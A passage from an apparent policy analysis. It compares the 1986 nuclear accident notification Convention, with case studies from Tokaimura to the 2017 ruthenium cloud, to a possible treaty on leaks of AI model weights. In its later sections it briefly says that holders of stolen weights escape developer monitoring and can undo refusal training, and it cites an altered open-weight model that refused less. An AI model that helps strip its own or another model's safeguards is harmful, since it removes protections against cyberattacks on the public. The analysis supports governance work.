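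### Tokaimura, 1999

On 30 September 1999, workers at a uranium-processing plant in Tokaimura, 120 kilometres north-east of Tokyo, poured several times the permitted amount of enriched uranium into a tank. This started a nuclear chain reaction that continued on and off for about 17 hours. Three workers developed acute radiation syndrome, according to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999). The authorities evacuated some 161 people from within about 350 metres of the plant and advised about 310,000 others to stay indoors for about 18 hours.

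Little radioactive material escaped. The main danger was radiation coming directly from the tank. In its *Media Advisory*, the IAEA considered a significant release unlikely, apart from short-lived gases.

According to the IAEA's *Accident at the Tokaimura Fuel Conversion Plant* (1999), the agency learned of the accident at about 9 a.m. in Vienna, nearly five and a half hours after it began, and contacted the Japanese authorities itself. Japan then supplied information voluntarily. It considered that the accident had not triggered the Convention, and the IAEA agreed. The agency described the information as "not pursuant to" the Convention, so Japan does not seem to have used even Article 3, which covers voluntary notices.

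The trigger worked here as the American expert had wanted in 1986. Nobody abroad needed protection, so Japan had no duty to warn anyone. But so many governments sent questions through their official contact points that the agency used its emergency centre anyway and issued six status reports. Some governments probably wanted to check for themselves that the accident could not affect them.

The IAEA's legal reasoning is also slightly incomplete. In its mission report, written weeks later, the IAEA notes that the accident did not result in a release across a border. But Article 1 also covers an accident that "may" result in one, and on 30 September the chain reaction was still going and nobody knew when it would stop. Japan was probably still right not to notify, because the tank held far less radioactive material than a reactor core and the plant is hundreds of kilometres from any other country.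 However, a state has to decide whether to notify before it knows how the accident will end, so a good outcome does not prove that its silence was justified.

The domestic-measures trigger would have required Japan to notify as soon as it evacuated the plant's neighbours. The Dutch test, which depended on what a country's own regulations called for, is harder to apply. Local guidelines recommended that people take shelter if they might receive 10 to 50 millisieverts, and evacuate or move into a concrete building above that. But the authorities had no procedures for an accidental chain reaction, which planners had considered unrealistic. A trigger based on a country's regulations may miss accidents that its planners did not expect.

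### Fukushima, 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Japan's regulator initially estimated that the release into the air was about a tenth of Chernobyl's, according to Diplomatic Courier. The following month, when the plant deliberately discharged contaminated water into the sea to make room for more radioactive water, Japanese ministers explained how they understood their duty to notify.

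Fukushima Daiichi discharged 10,393 tons of water between 4 and 10 April, with radioactivity around 100 times the legal limit, depending on the sample, according to *Fukushima Daiichi water only lightly contaminated* (Maclean's). On 5 April, *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world* (Kyodo News, 2011) reported that Foreign Minister Matsumoto said Japan had notified the IAEA in accordance with the Convention. Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, said Japan had contacted the agency rather than individual neighbours because the plant was on the Pacific coast. He added that the water would "not cause immediate radioactive contamination in neighboring countries".

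The ministers' statements do not show which article Japan was applying. Under Article 2 a state may notify affected states through the IAEA, so telling only the agency can be enough. But Edano's reason fits Article 3 better. If the water could not affect any neighbour, Japan had no duty to tell anyone and gave notice voluntarily.

Edano may well have been right about the effects, since the ocean would have diluted ten thousand tons of lightly contaminated water long before it reached another coast. His use of the word "immediate" is less convincing, because Article 1 sets no time limit. Contamination that arrived after several months, in seawater or exported fish, would count if it could be significant.

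South Korea and China complained that Japan had not warned them before the discharge. The Convention gave them little support because it concerns accidents. The accident had made the discharge necessary, but Japan had planned it. No plume was moving quickly towards a border, so Japan could have asked its neighbours what they thought of the risk. An effect trigger allows a state in that position to decide alone that there is nothing to discuss.

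### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

On 2 October 2017, an Italian laboratory reported that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air over Milan. This radioactive metal forms in nuclear fuel and is normally absent from the atmosphere. The laboratory sent its report through the Ring of Five, an informal network of laboratories in 22 countries that compare traces of radioactivity. Later that day, the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway also reported ruthenium.

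Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, compiled more than 1,100 air measurements. Many were a few millibecquerels per cubic metre, or a few radioactive decays every thousand seconds in each cubic metre of air. The highest in Europe, in the Romanian town of Zimnicea, was 176 millibecquerels, and even that was harmless. But since the cloud covered most of a continent, the release must have been large. The study's estimate is 250 terabecquerels, nearly 500 times the ruthenium-106 released by an explosion at the Siberian plant Tomsk-7 in 1993. A commission of Russian and foreign experts estimated about 100 terabecquerels, according to BGE, the German company responsible for nuclear waste disposal.

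Masson and colleagues worked out the origin mainly by elimination. A damaged reactor would have released many other substances, and the filters contained almost none. A satellite burning up would have left more ruthenium at high altitude, but a station on an Austrian mountain measured 0.17 millibecquerels when one in the lowlands measured 4.9. Romania had the highest readings, but stations across roughly 600 kilometres of the country detected the cloud at about the same time, so it had already travelled far and spread out. Weather data showed that some of the air reaching Zimnicea on 30 September had passed close to Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex in the southern Urals, on 25 or 26 September.

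The filters also contained minute amounts of ruthenium-103, half of which decays in 39 days, compared with about a year for ruthenium-106. The researchers calculated from the ratio of the two that the fuel had left a reactor 530 to 590 days earlier. They suggested that the accident happened while a plant was reprocessing unusually fresh fuel, perhaps to make a radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) later found that the stable ruthenium on the filters was consistent with civilian nuclear activities. This matters because Article 1 covers fuel-cycle plants but not nuclear weapons.

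None of this proves that the release came from Mayak. IRSN, the French radiation protection institute where several of the researchers worked, called an incident there "one possible hypothesis" in *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018).

On 7 October the IAEA asked its European member states for measurements and possible sources. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 36 countries sent results, and that all of them, along with nine that had no means of measuring, denied that anything had happened on their territory. Although the agency had hundreds of readings, it said it could not locate the source "without factual reporting from a State of the origin", the state that is supposed to report first under the Convention.

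Russia has been bound by the Convention since January 1987, according to the IAEA's treaty records. It denied that there had been an accident, rather than arguing that the release was too small to report. The state nuclear company Rosatom said all its plants were working normally. Russia's weather service published high readings from two stations near Mayak, one of them 986 times the previous month's level. It said the readings were far below the permitted limit, and it did not identify the source. The environment ministry called the service's assessment "incompetent", according to The Moscow Times (2017). In December a senior Mayak official came slightly closer to admitting that the ruthenium might have come from his plant, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2017), but Rosatom continued to deny it.

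Russia invited foreign experts to join a commission, which met in January and April 2018. According to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, European regulators asked for measurements at the site but did not get them, and the commission reached no joint conclusion on the source of the ruthenium.

France's nuclear regulator, ASN, assumed that the Convention required the state of origin to report the release. No country had done so "as required by the 1986 convention", according to ASN's *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*. But ASN also found that the ruthenium levels in Europe had no consequences for health. If they could not have mattered in any other country, Article 1 did not apply, and even a state that admitted the accident could have defended not reporting it.

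The case that a duty arose is stronger for the first hours, before anyone knew where the ruthenium would come down. IRSN estimated that food might have exceeded European contamination limits within a few tens of kilometres of the source. If the source was Mayak, the nearest foreign country is Kazakhstan, well over 100 kilometres away, so a dry cloud would probably have caused no significant contamination there. But rain could have changed that, and on the day of the release nobody could be certain where it would fall. In south-eastern Bulgaria, where it rained, Masson and colleagues report up to several tens of becquerels per kilogram in plants, compared with thousandths of a becquerel in the dry west of the country.

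French officials differed on how far to act on the same harmless readings. Charlton (2017) reported in *Russia named as likely source of Europe radioactivity spike* that IRSN suggested random checks on food from the region as a precaution. ASN saw no reason for systematic checks. The two positions are compatible, but a government interpreting "significance" could cite either.

A different trigger would have weakened Russia's legal position. Italy's first proposal in 1986 covered any significant release, and this was clearly one if it came from Russia. It is less certain that the release would have met the domestic-measures trigger. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, IRSN thought that concentrations near the source were probably high enough to call for protective measures for several kilometres around. Russia announced no such measures, and a government that denies an accident is unlikely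 to evacuate people because of it. The Dutch test would have applied even without such measures if Russian regulations called for an extensive response, but no wording would have made a government report an accident that it was determined to deny.

### The European rule and the Krško alert

Fifteen months after the Vienna negotiations ended, the European Community adopted a rule much closer to what Italy had wanted. Council Decision 87/600/Euratom of December 1987 applies when a member state decides to take widespread measures to protect its own population, either because an accident has caused or is likely to cause a significant radioactive release, or because abnormal radioactivity that threatens public health has been detected. The state must immediately tell the European Commission and the member states likely to be affected what it is doing and why. The Commission then informs all the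 other member states, which report their own radioactivity measurements and protective measures in return.

Unlike the 1986 proposals, the rule also applies to countries that receive fallout. A member state in Sweden's position in 1986 would arguably have had to report once it restricted grazing, even if the state of origin had said nothing. But the rule has the same weakness as the Austrian, Italian and Swiss draft, because a government can delay the notice by delaying the measures.

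The main objection to triggers that do not require effects abroad is that they produce unnecessary warnings. An incident in Slovenia gives some idea of how serious this problem is. On 4 June 2008 the Krško nuclear plant lost cooling water through a faulty valve. The water stayed inside the containment building and nobody outside needed protection, according to ISPRA's *Information note on the accident occured at the Krsko nuclear power plant*. Neither the Convention nor the European rule required a notice.

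Slovenia sent a warning anyway, at 5.38 p.m. according to the European Commission (2008), which forwarded it to all 27 member states. Countries often used the system, an EU spokesman told DW's *Nuclear Alert* (2008), but the Commission seldom considered a warning serious enough to send to everyone. Accounts of what went wrong differ. According to World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy*, Slovenia's regulator may have sent the Commission the wrong form, which made the leak look like a possible disaster. Bellona (2008) reported that the Commission got the correct form and that some neighbours, including Austria and Hungary, were first told it was only an exercise.

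The Slovenian government reportedly apologised. Austria's environment minister said the episode cast serious doubt on Slovenia's warnings, though his government opposed nuclear power and had often lobbied against its neighbours' plants. His German counterpart, Sigmar Gabriel, preferred getting an unnecessary alert to getting too few. The Commission defended its decision and promised to do the same next time, according to Trend's *EU defends Slovenia nuclear alert, promises more in future* (2008).

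Slovenia suffered some embarrassment and lost its neighbours' trust over the unnecessary warning, which also led to a few days of alarming headlines. If Bellona is right, much of the damage came from contradictory messages rather than from the decision to notify. But one such alert in two decades is weak evidence about a rule that would produce many. Officials who received harmless notices every week might stop reading them carefully, and a government that had been through Slovenia's experience might hesitate to send another.

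### Detection without the state of origin

| Accident | Protective measures outside the site | Official position on effects abroad | How the news reached other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Evacuation | Officials had not expected any | Swedish instruments, then Moscow |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | Evacuation and sheltering | None | The IAEA, using information from Japan |
| Fukushima water discharge, 2011 | Evacuation already in place | None "immediate" | Japan told the IAEA |
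| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | None announced | Russia denied any accident | An Italian laboratory |

Four cases, two of them in Japan and one from before the treaty, are too few to establish how well the trigger works. The sample is also biased, because it leaves out any release that no government admitted and no instrument detected. Still, a narrow trigger does not always lead to silence, since Japan shared information about an accident it considered outside the Convention. At Chernobyl and in 2017, when the state of origin did not report the release, other countries detected it themselves.

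Most laboratories in the Ring of Five can detect airborne radioactivity at a hundredth of a millibecquerel per cubic metre or less, far below any level that could hurt someone. Monitoring can therefore expose a government that has misjudged its accident or lied about it, and the risk of exposure gives governments a reason to notify.

Monitoring by other countries is a poor substitute for a warning. If the ruthenium came from Mayak, the Italian message was sent about a week after the release, partly because many European laboratories change their filters only once a week. By then the cloud had left eastern Romania. A dangerous cloud would have set off alarms sooner, as one did at Forsmark, but only once it had arrived.

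Laboratories also need to share what they find, but the Convention does not oblige affected states to do so. After the ruthenium episode, HERCA, the association of European radiation protection authorities, invited its members to report clearly abnormal readings through the official IAEA and EU systems, according to its *Sharing Actively Information among Competent Authorities in case of Abnormal Observations*. This helps to fill the gap, but reporting under it is voluntary.

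Other states have no comparable way to detect the copying of AI weights, because no instrument on their territory will react when someone copies files from a developer abroad. They may find out if the thief publishes or sells the weights, or uses the model in a way that reveals where it came from, but not if the thief keeps the copy secret. If a treaty on weight leaks let the state of origin judge whether other states might be affected, that state could be wrong, or lie, for years without anybody noticing.

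## What becomes of "transboundary" when a copy can go anywhere?

The border condition in Article 1 excludes accidents with purely domestic effects from the Convention and determines which states the state of origin must warn directly. It can do both because fallout follows the weather and becomes less concentrated as it spreads. A copy of an AI model's weights stays complete at any distance, and it can reach the far side of the world over the internet about as fast as it can reach a neighbouring country.

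### What the border does for fallout

Even after Chernobyl, the worst accident at a nuclear plant, most countries received too little fallout to need protection. In its later study of the environmental consequences, the IAEA classed land as contaminated if it had at least 37 kilobecquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, partly because people living with that much received about 1 mSv in the first year. The study lists nine present-day countries outside the former Soviet Union with land above that level, from 12,000 square kilometres in Sweden to 300 each in Slovenia and Italy. A government in South America had no such land and could concentrate on imported food.

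Distance explains only part of the pattern. Grains of nuclear fuel, up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, travelled a few tens of kilometres, while gases and finer particles travelled thousands. Most of the Nordic fallout came down where it rained. Copenhagen and Stockholm are about equally far from Chernobyl, but Sweden received an average of 10 kilobecquerels per square metre and Denmark only 1.2, according to SSI, the Swedish radiation protection institute. The wind also shifted through every direction in the first five days. It was carrying material towards Sweden and Finland on the morning of 26 April, and towards Turkey in early May.

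Meteorologists can predict where a radioactive plume will travel and come down, although the calculation is complicated. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has designated centres that deliver these forecasts within three hours of a request from a government or the IAEA, according to WMO's *Introduction to the RSMC specialization*. A state of origin can use such a forecast to judge whether an accident is likely to affect other states and, if so, which ones to notify. Choosing whom to notify matters less, because the IAEA passes each notice on to almost every government anyway.

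### A model with three states

A simple model shows what happens to both jobs when weights replace fallout. The model is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented.

For fallout, a foreign state's exposure depends on how much material escapes and on a dispersion factor, which falls with distance and changes with the weather:

exposure of a state = amount released × dispersion factor for that state

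The state of origin must give notice if any foreign state's exposure reaches a threshold, here 5. State A borders the state of origin, state B is 500 kilometres away and state C is 5,000 kilometres away. When the wind blows towards A, the dispersion factors for A, B and C are 0.02, 0.001 and 0.00001. When it turns towards B, A's factor falls to 0.001 and B's rises to 0.006.

For weights, severity replaces the amount released. It stands for the harm that somebody with the copy could do to one state. The chance that a holder uses the copy against a particular state replaces the dispersion factor:

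exposure of a state = severity × chance of use against that state

Suppose this chance is 0.02 for all three states.

| Case | State A | State B | State C | States at or above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of 1,000, wind towards A | 20 | 1 | 0.01 | A |
| Release of 1,000, wind towards B | 1 | 6 | 0.01 | B |
| Release of 100, wind towards A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | None |
| Leak with a severity of 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 | All |
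| Leak with a severity of 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |

For fallout, the border condition lets the small release go unreported, and after the large one it makes the duty to warn A or B depend on the wind. For weights it does neither, because all three states are always on the same side of the threshold. The dividing line is a severity of 250, since 250 × 0.02 = 5. Notification in this model therefore depends only on how severe the leak is, and what makes a leak severe is a hard question. Moving a reactor 1,500 kilometres inland can turn a notifiable accident into a domestic one, but moving a developer's data centre inland doesn't affect whether a leak is notifiable.

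A reactor accident usually does the most damage in the country where it happens. Ukraine, Belarus and Russia received 71 percent of the caesium-137 that Chernobyl deposited in Europe, according to the IAEA. But after a leak of AI weights, the developer's own country may be in no more danger than any other, so a lack of harm there is weak evidence that other countries are safe.

The Convention's wording would produce even more notices than the model. The model multiplies harm by its probability, so a government can discount unlikely harm, whereas under Article 1 significant effects abroad need only be possible. In the last row of the table, each state's exposure is 2, too low for a notice. But nobody can rule out that someone will use the copy against one of them, and the harm would then be 100, twenty times the threshold. A government that applied "may" and "could" literally would have to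 notify all three states.

The model also treats the chance of use as fixed, although it grows as the copy spreads. SSI estimates that more than a tenth of Chernobyl's caesium-137 fell on the Nordic countries, and what fell there could not also fall elsewhere. But someone who uses leaked weights against one state can use them against another the next day, and can also pass on copies. If each holder has an independent 2 percent chance of using the weights against a given state, the chance that at least one of *n* holders does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2 percent for one holder, 18 percent for ten and 87 percent for a hundred. An estimate made on the day of the leak may therefore be far too low a month later. Fallout usually becomes less dangerous in that time. Iodine-131, the main concern in the first weeks after Chernobyl, has a half-life of eight days.

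### Who holds the copy

The assumption that every state faces the same chance is most realistic when somebody posts the weights publicly, which can happen by mistake. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that in March 2026 a default setting in a content management system at Anthropic, which develops Claude, made uploaded files public and exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. These were documents rather than weights, but a similar mistake could let anyone download a model. Among thousands of holders, some would probably be hostile to any given country, so no government could be sure that the leak did not concern it.

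A sale puts the copy in fewer hands, at least at first. The trade in exploits, software that uses a flaw in a device to break into it, suggests what might happen next. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploit components from his employer over three years. He sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The contractor had meant to sell the software only to the US government and selected allies, but the broker advertises itself as a reseller to various customers, including the Russian government. Investigators who identify the buyer may still not know who will end up with the software. A government deciding whom to warn about sold weights would have the same difficulty.

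A government that steals weights in secret has good reasons to keep them to itself, because its advantage lasts only while its rivals lack the model and every copy it shares might expose the theft. It is also likely to use the model against some states and not others. Suppose the thief is hostile to state A, indifferent to B and allied with C, and the chances that it uses the model against them are 0.05, 0.004 and 0.0005. With a severity of 1,000, their exposures are 50, 4 and 0.5, so only A is above the threshold of 5. An effect trigger would again distinguish between states, but by their relations with the thief rather than by distance.

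But the state of origin can make this calculation only if it knows who the thief is. Suppose its investigators suspect three governments equally. Each government is hostile to a different one of the three states, indifferent to another and allied with the third. The chances for each relationship are the same as before. Each state's overall chance is then the average of 0.05, 0.004 and 0.0005, or about 0.018, and its exposure is 18. All three states are above the threshold again, so a government that cannot identify the thief has to treat them alike, even if only one is in danger.

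Finally, the police may seize a copy before it spreads. For example, an employee might copy the weights onto a drive, and officers might arrest him with it at the airport. If that was the only copy, the leak can't harm any other state, so it is false that any leak may reach every state. But the government has to be confident that there was only one copy. The developer's records may show a single transfer, and the drive may show that nobody has opened the files since, but neither proves that no other copy exists. The longer the employee had the drive, the harder it is to justify not warning other states.

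### Aims, exposure and defences

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes how a kit of 23 iPhone exploits reached three groups of users in a single year. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it in highly targeted operations. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on Ukrainian websites, which delivered it only to selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites that attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere, mainly to steal cryptocurrency.

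Some of the software may have come from the United States. Two former employees of the American contractor L3Harris told the news site TechCrunch that the company's hacking division developed at least part of Coruna, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*.

The users of Coruna deployed largely the same exploits, but their aims determined who was harmed. The espionage group targeted Ukrainians, while the criminals targeted anyone with money on their phone. DarkSword, a later set of iPhone exploits, followed a similar pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group found several groups using it against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Distance from the developer would not have predicted those four countries.

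The harm also depended on the software, settings and data on each victim's phone. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first caught anyone using the kit, Apple fixed one of the main flaws that Coruna exploited. People who had installed the update were safe from that exploit. The kit also stopped running if a phone was in Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who expect targeted attacks. The criminals' software searched for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details, so it found little to steal from people who kept neither on their phones.

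Exploits are an imperfect comparison, because each one stops working on a device once the owner installs the fix, while a leaked model with strong hacking skills may find new flaws. But the risk to a state would still depend on its exposure and defences. A state whose hospitals and power stations run on old software connected to the internet has more to lose than one with few such systems.

Some targets of attackers with a leaked model may also have had a strong model to help with their defence. Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, so that they could improve their security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the browser developer Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with the help of the preview version. Everyone who installs the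 new version of Firefox benefits from those fixes, but a country that relies on software nobody has checked in this way gets no similar protection.

The model can represent such differences with a vulnerability factor. Suppose again that the severity is 1,000 and the chance of use is 0.02 everywhere, but that state A is fully vulnerable, B half as vulnerable and C a tenth as vulnerable. Their exposures are 20, 10 and 2, and C falls below the threshold. So even a public posting may endanger some states more than others.

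### What the state of origin can forecast

An effect trigger requires the state of origin to estimate these differences when notice is due, and it will rarely have the information to do so. It would need to know who has the copy, what they want, whom they might give it to and how well each foreign state protects its computers. Governments usually keep this last fact secret, even from their allies, because it would help an attacker.

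Tracking a leak for longer does not necessarily reveal how it spreads. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked Coruna for most of 2025 and retrieved the complete kit, but still could not explain how the exploits had passed from one group to another. When it first captured part of the kit in February, it could not have predicted that visitors to Ukrainian shopping websites would be among the next targets. A government that had learned of the leak then could have warned every state or none, but it would have had little reason to single out Ukraine.

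Without evidence, people have to guess. In April 2026 journalists reported that a few members of a private group on the chat platform Discord had gained access to Claude Mythos. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, concluded that if a random online group could get in, China already had. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports no evidence for this. Lindner may be right, since intelligence agencies have more resources than hobbyists. But a government that reasoned this way would conclude after every breach that its most capable rivals probably had the model, whatever had happened.

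### Every leak or none

If possible harm abroad is enough to trigger notification, the state of origin would have to report practically every leak of a capable model to every other state. The border condition would remain in the treaty but exclude almost nothing. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with psychological harm from chatbots, which is so widespread that it always meets a cross-border test.

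Many of these notices would give the recipients little to act on. After a reactor accident, a government can use a warning with a forecast to decide where to send its measuring teams. A notice that an unknown person may have a copy of a model and may use it against any country offers no comparable guidance. It could still prompt governments to install security updates sooner and watch their networks more closely, which would be of some use after a serious leak. But if such notices were frequent, recipients might pay less attention to them and senders might become more reluctant to issue them, which is the risk the Krško alert raised.

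The opposite failure arises because Article 2 requires the state of origin to notify the affected states, which presupposes that it can identify them. A government that wanted to keep a leak quiet could say that it had no reason to expect harm in any particular country and therefore had nobody to notify. This argument is plausible enough for a government to use, but it is not very strong, because Article 1 requires only that the release could matter for "another State" and does not say that anyone must be able to name that state.

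Judging the risk to each state separately can also lead a government to stay silent about a leak that will very likely hurt someone. Suppose a leaked copy has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm in each of the 192 other members of the United Nations, and that these chances are independent. The government can truthfully say of any one state that serious harm there is very unlikely, but the chance that at least one state suffers it is 1 − 0.99¹⁹², or about 85 percent. Fallout can raise the same problem when the wind is unpredictable, but a plume threatens a limited number of countries and a forecast soon narrows them down. With leaked weights, the list of states at risk may stay just as long for years.

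A treaty that borrowed the 1986 wording would therefore allow two governments with identical leaks to reach opposite conclusions, in good faith, about whether they had to notify other states. The greater danger is probably that a government would stay silent, because disclosure would damage customers' trust in the developer and force the government to admit that it had failed to protect a strategic technology, and because other states would be unlikely to discover the leak on their own.

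Warning every state also carries a risk that does not arise with fallout, because a plume does not change course when someone reports it. If a government stole the weights, a notice to all states would also reach the thief. That government would learn that the developer had discovered the theft, and it could destroy evidence or use the model before its targets had strengthened their defences. Choosing recipients would therefore still matter, but mainly to decide whom to leave out or tell later. The border condition cannot help with that, because it was designed to identify victims rather than suspects.

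### Breaches that stay at home

Some breaches do not raise this problem, because nobody outside the developer's control obtains a copy. The Discord group's access to Mythos seems to have been one. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's address using details of Anthropic's practices exposed in an earlier breach at another company. Fortune called this a leak in its headline, but the article describes people using the model, not copying its weights. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

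An intruder who gains access to a model without copying it can still cause harm abroad, for example by using it to attack a foreign bank, just as a thief with the weights could. The Discord group had reportedly used Mythos continuously since the day it was announced, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote about it. But the developer can end the danger by closing the account, and if it has kept records of the requests, it can also check what the intruders did. The state of origin can then establish with some confidence that no other country was affected, which it can almost never do after a copy has left the country.

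Other breaches belong in the same category, such as when a thief takes an encrypted file without the key or an employee moves weights to an unauthorised computer inside the company's network. The exposure of Anthropic's internal documents was embarrassing, but documents such as a draft announcement can't be used to run a model.

All of these incidents remain domestic because the developer controls the weights, and that control has little to do with national borders. A company may send weights to its own data centre in another country every day without a leak. But somebody who copies them onto a drive in California and uses them from there to attack a bank in Brazil has harmed another state, even though the copy never left the United States.

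## When would a leak matter enough to another state?

If almost any leaked weights could reach every state, a treaty modelled on the 1986 Convention would have to sort leaks by how much harm they could do. Governments have a unit of dose for radiation and agreed levels at which to act, but they have no such unit or levels for AI models.

A given radiation dose also does about the same damage to a person in any country, whoever caused the accident. The harm from a leaked model depends on what the model can do, who runs it, and whether that person could have downloaded an equally good one for free. A model may be very good at breaking into computers but useless for making a pathogen, so even a perfect scale for one skill would not cover the other.

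Governments could judge a leak's importance by an existing measure: the danger level the developer assigned to the model, the results of government tests, the computing power used to train it, or the model's lead over open-weight models.

### Developers' danger levels

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, a level that the company defines in its own safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

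- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8 into working exploits. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did well on that test too, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an exploit that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a prepared file.

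A treaty could require notice whenever a model at this level leaks. The developer would already have classified the model, so officials could apply the rule within minutes, without estimating harm in another country. But OpenAI wrote the definition, can change it later, and judged its own model against it. Other developers have their own scales, so a government might have to report a leak from one company but not an equally dangerous leak from another.

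A leak may also happen before the developer has finished assessing the model. In August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. If a thief had copied the weights that month, the government would have had to decide whether that uncertainty was enough to require a warning to other states. It probably would have been enough under a rule worded like Article 1, which depends on what "could" happen.

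Negotiators would also have to choose the level at which a leak requires a warning. OpenAI has treated some models as High, one step below Critical, since February 2026. By September, a rule set at High would have covered leaks of several OpenAI models, while a rule set at Critical would have covered only leaks of Astra.

Whichever level they chose would have to describe the model without its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. A thief would have much less trouble getting that help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the British government, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that someone who holds the weights escapes the developer's monitoring and can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse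 harmful requests.

After researchers at Anthropic altered GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it refused less and could still do most of its normal work (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A stolen copy of a model may therefore be more dangerous than the same model offered to paying customers.

### Government tests

If governments did the testing, companies would no longer be judging their own models. AISI gives models short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also tests them on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that they have to break into. One range imitates a company with about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking when AISI ran its tests in mid-2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus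 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

A treaty could count a leak as significant if the leaked model can finish such a range. Other governments could repeat the test to check the result. But AISI's ranges have no security staff to notice an intruder and respond, so a model that finishes one might still fail against a well-defended bank.

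Test scores can also overstate a model's skill. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, examined successful attempts by GLM-5.3 to find flaws in public code. In about 80 percent of them, the model reached its answer partly by using code it had reconstructed from memory, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model may have recognised some of those flaws rather than discovered them, which it could not do with a flaw nobody had yet described.

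A more basic problem is that governments can test only the models they have access to. When British and American officials assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, they could run only some of their tests because of how they had to host it, TechInformed reports. Its developer was about to publish that model, but a thief might take one that no government has seen.

### Training compute

Every model has a figure for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it, whether or not anyone has tested the model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training data. For a model with 200 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, that gives

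6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developer knows roughly what this number will be before training begins. But the formula includes only the amount of training data, not what the model learns from it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Another developer could use the same number of operations to train a harmless translation model.

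A compute threshold also goes out of date. In August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year (*Open-weight models*). A threshold that catches every dangerous model today may next year miss smaller models that are just as capable. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which leaks to examine closely than for measuring how severe they are.

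### The lead over open-weight models

Marginal capability is what a leaked model lets its holder do beyond what free models already allow. It falls when somebody publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download, because a thief then gains much less by stealing the first one. The first model's danger level, test scores and training compute stay the same, so they don't reflect this change.

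Researchers usually measure the lead in months, by asking how long ago closed models first did as well as the best open-weight model does now. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, using an index that combines many tests. AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. The latest estimate for cyber skills, from October, includes GLM-5.3 and puts the lag at 6 to 7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

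The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, has also tested open-weight models. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind overall. In an assessment completed in July, CAISI likened GLM-5.2's overall abilities to those of a closed model from December 2025 and its cyber skills to those of one from February 2026.

| Open-weight model | Tester | What the tests covered | Approximate lag |
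|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall ability | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber skills | 4 months |
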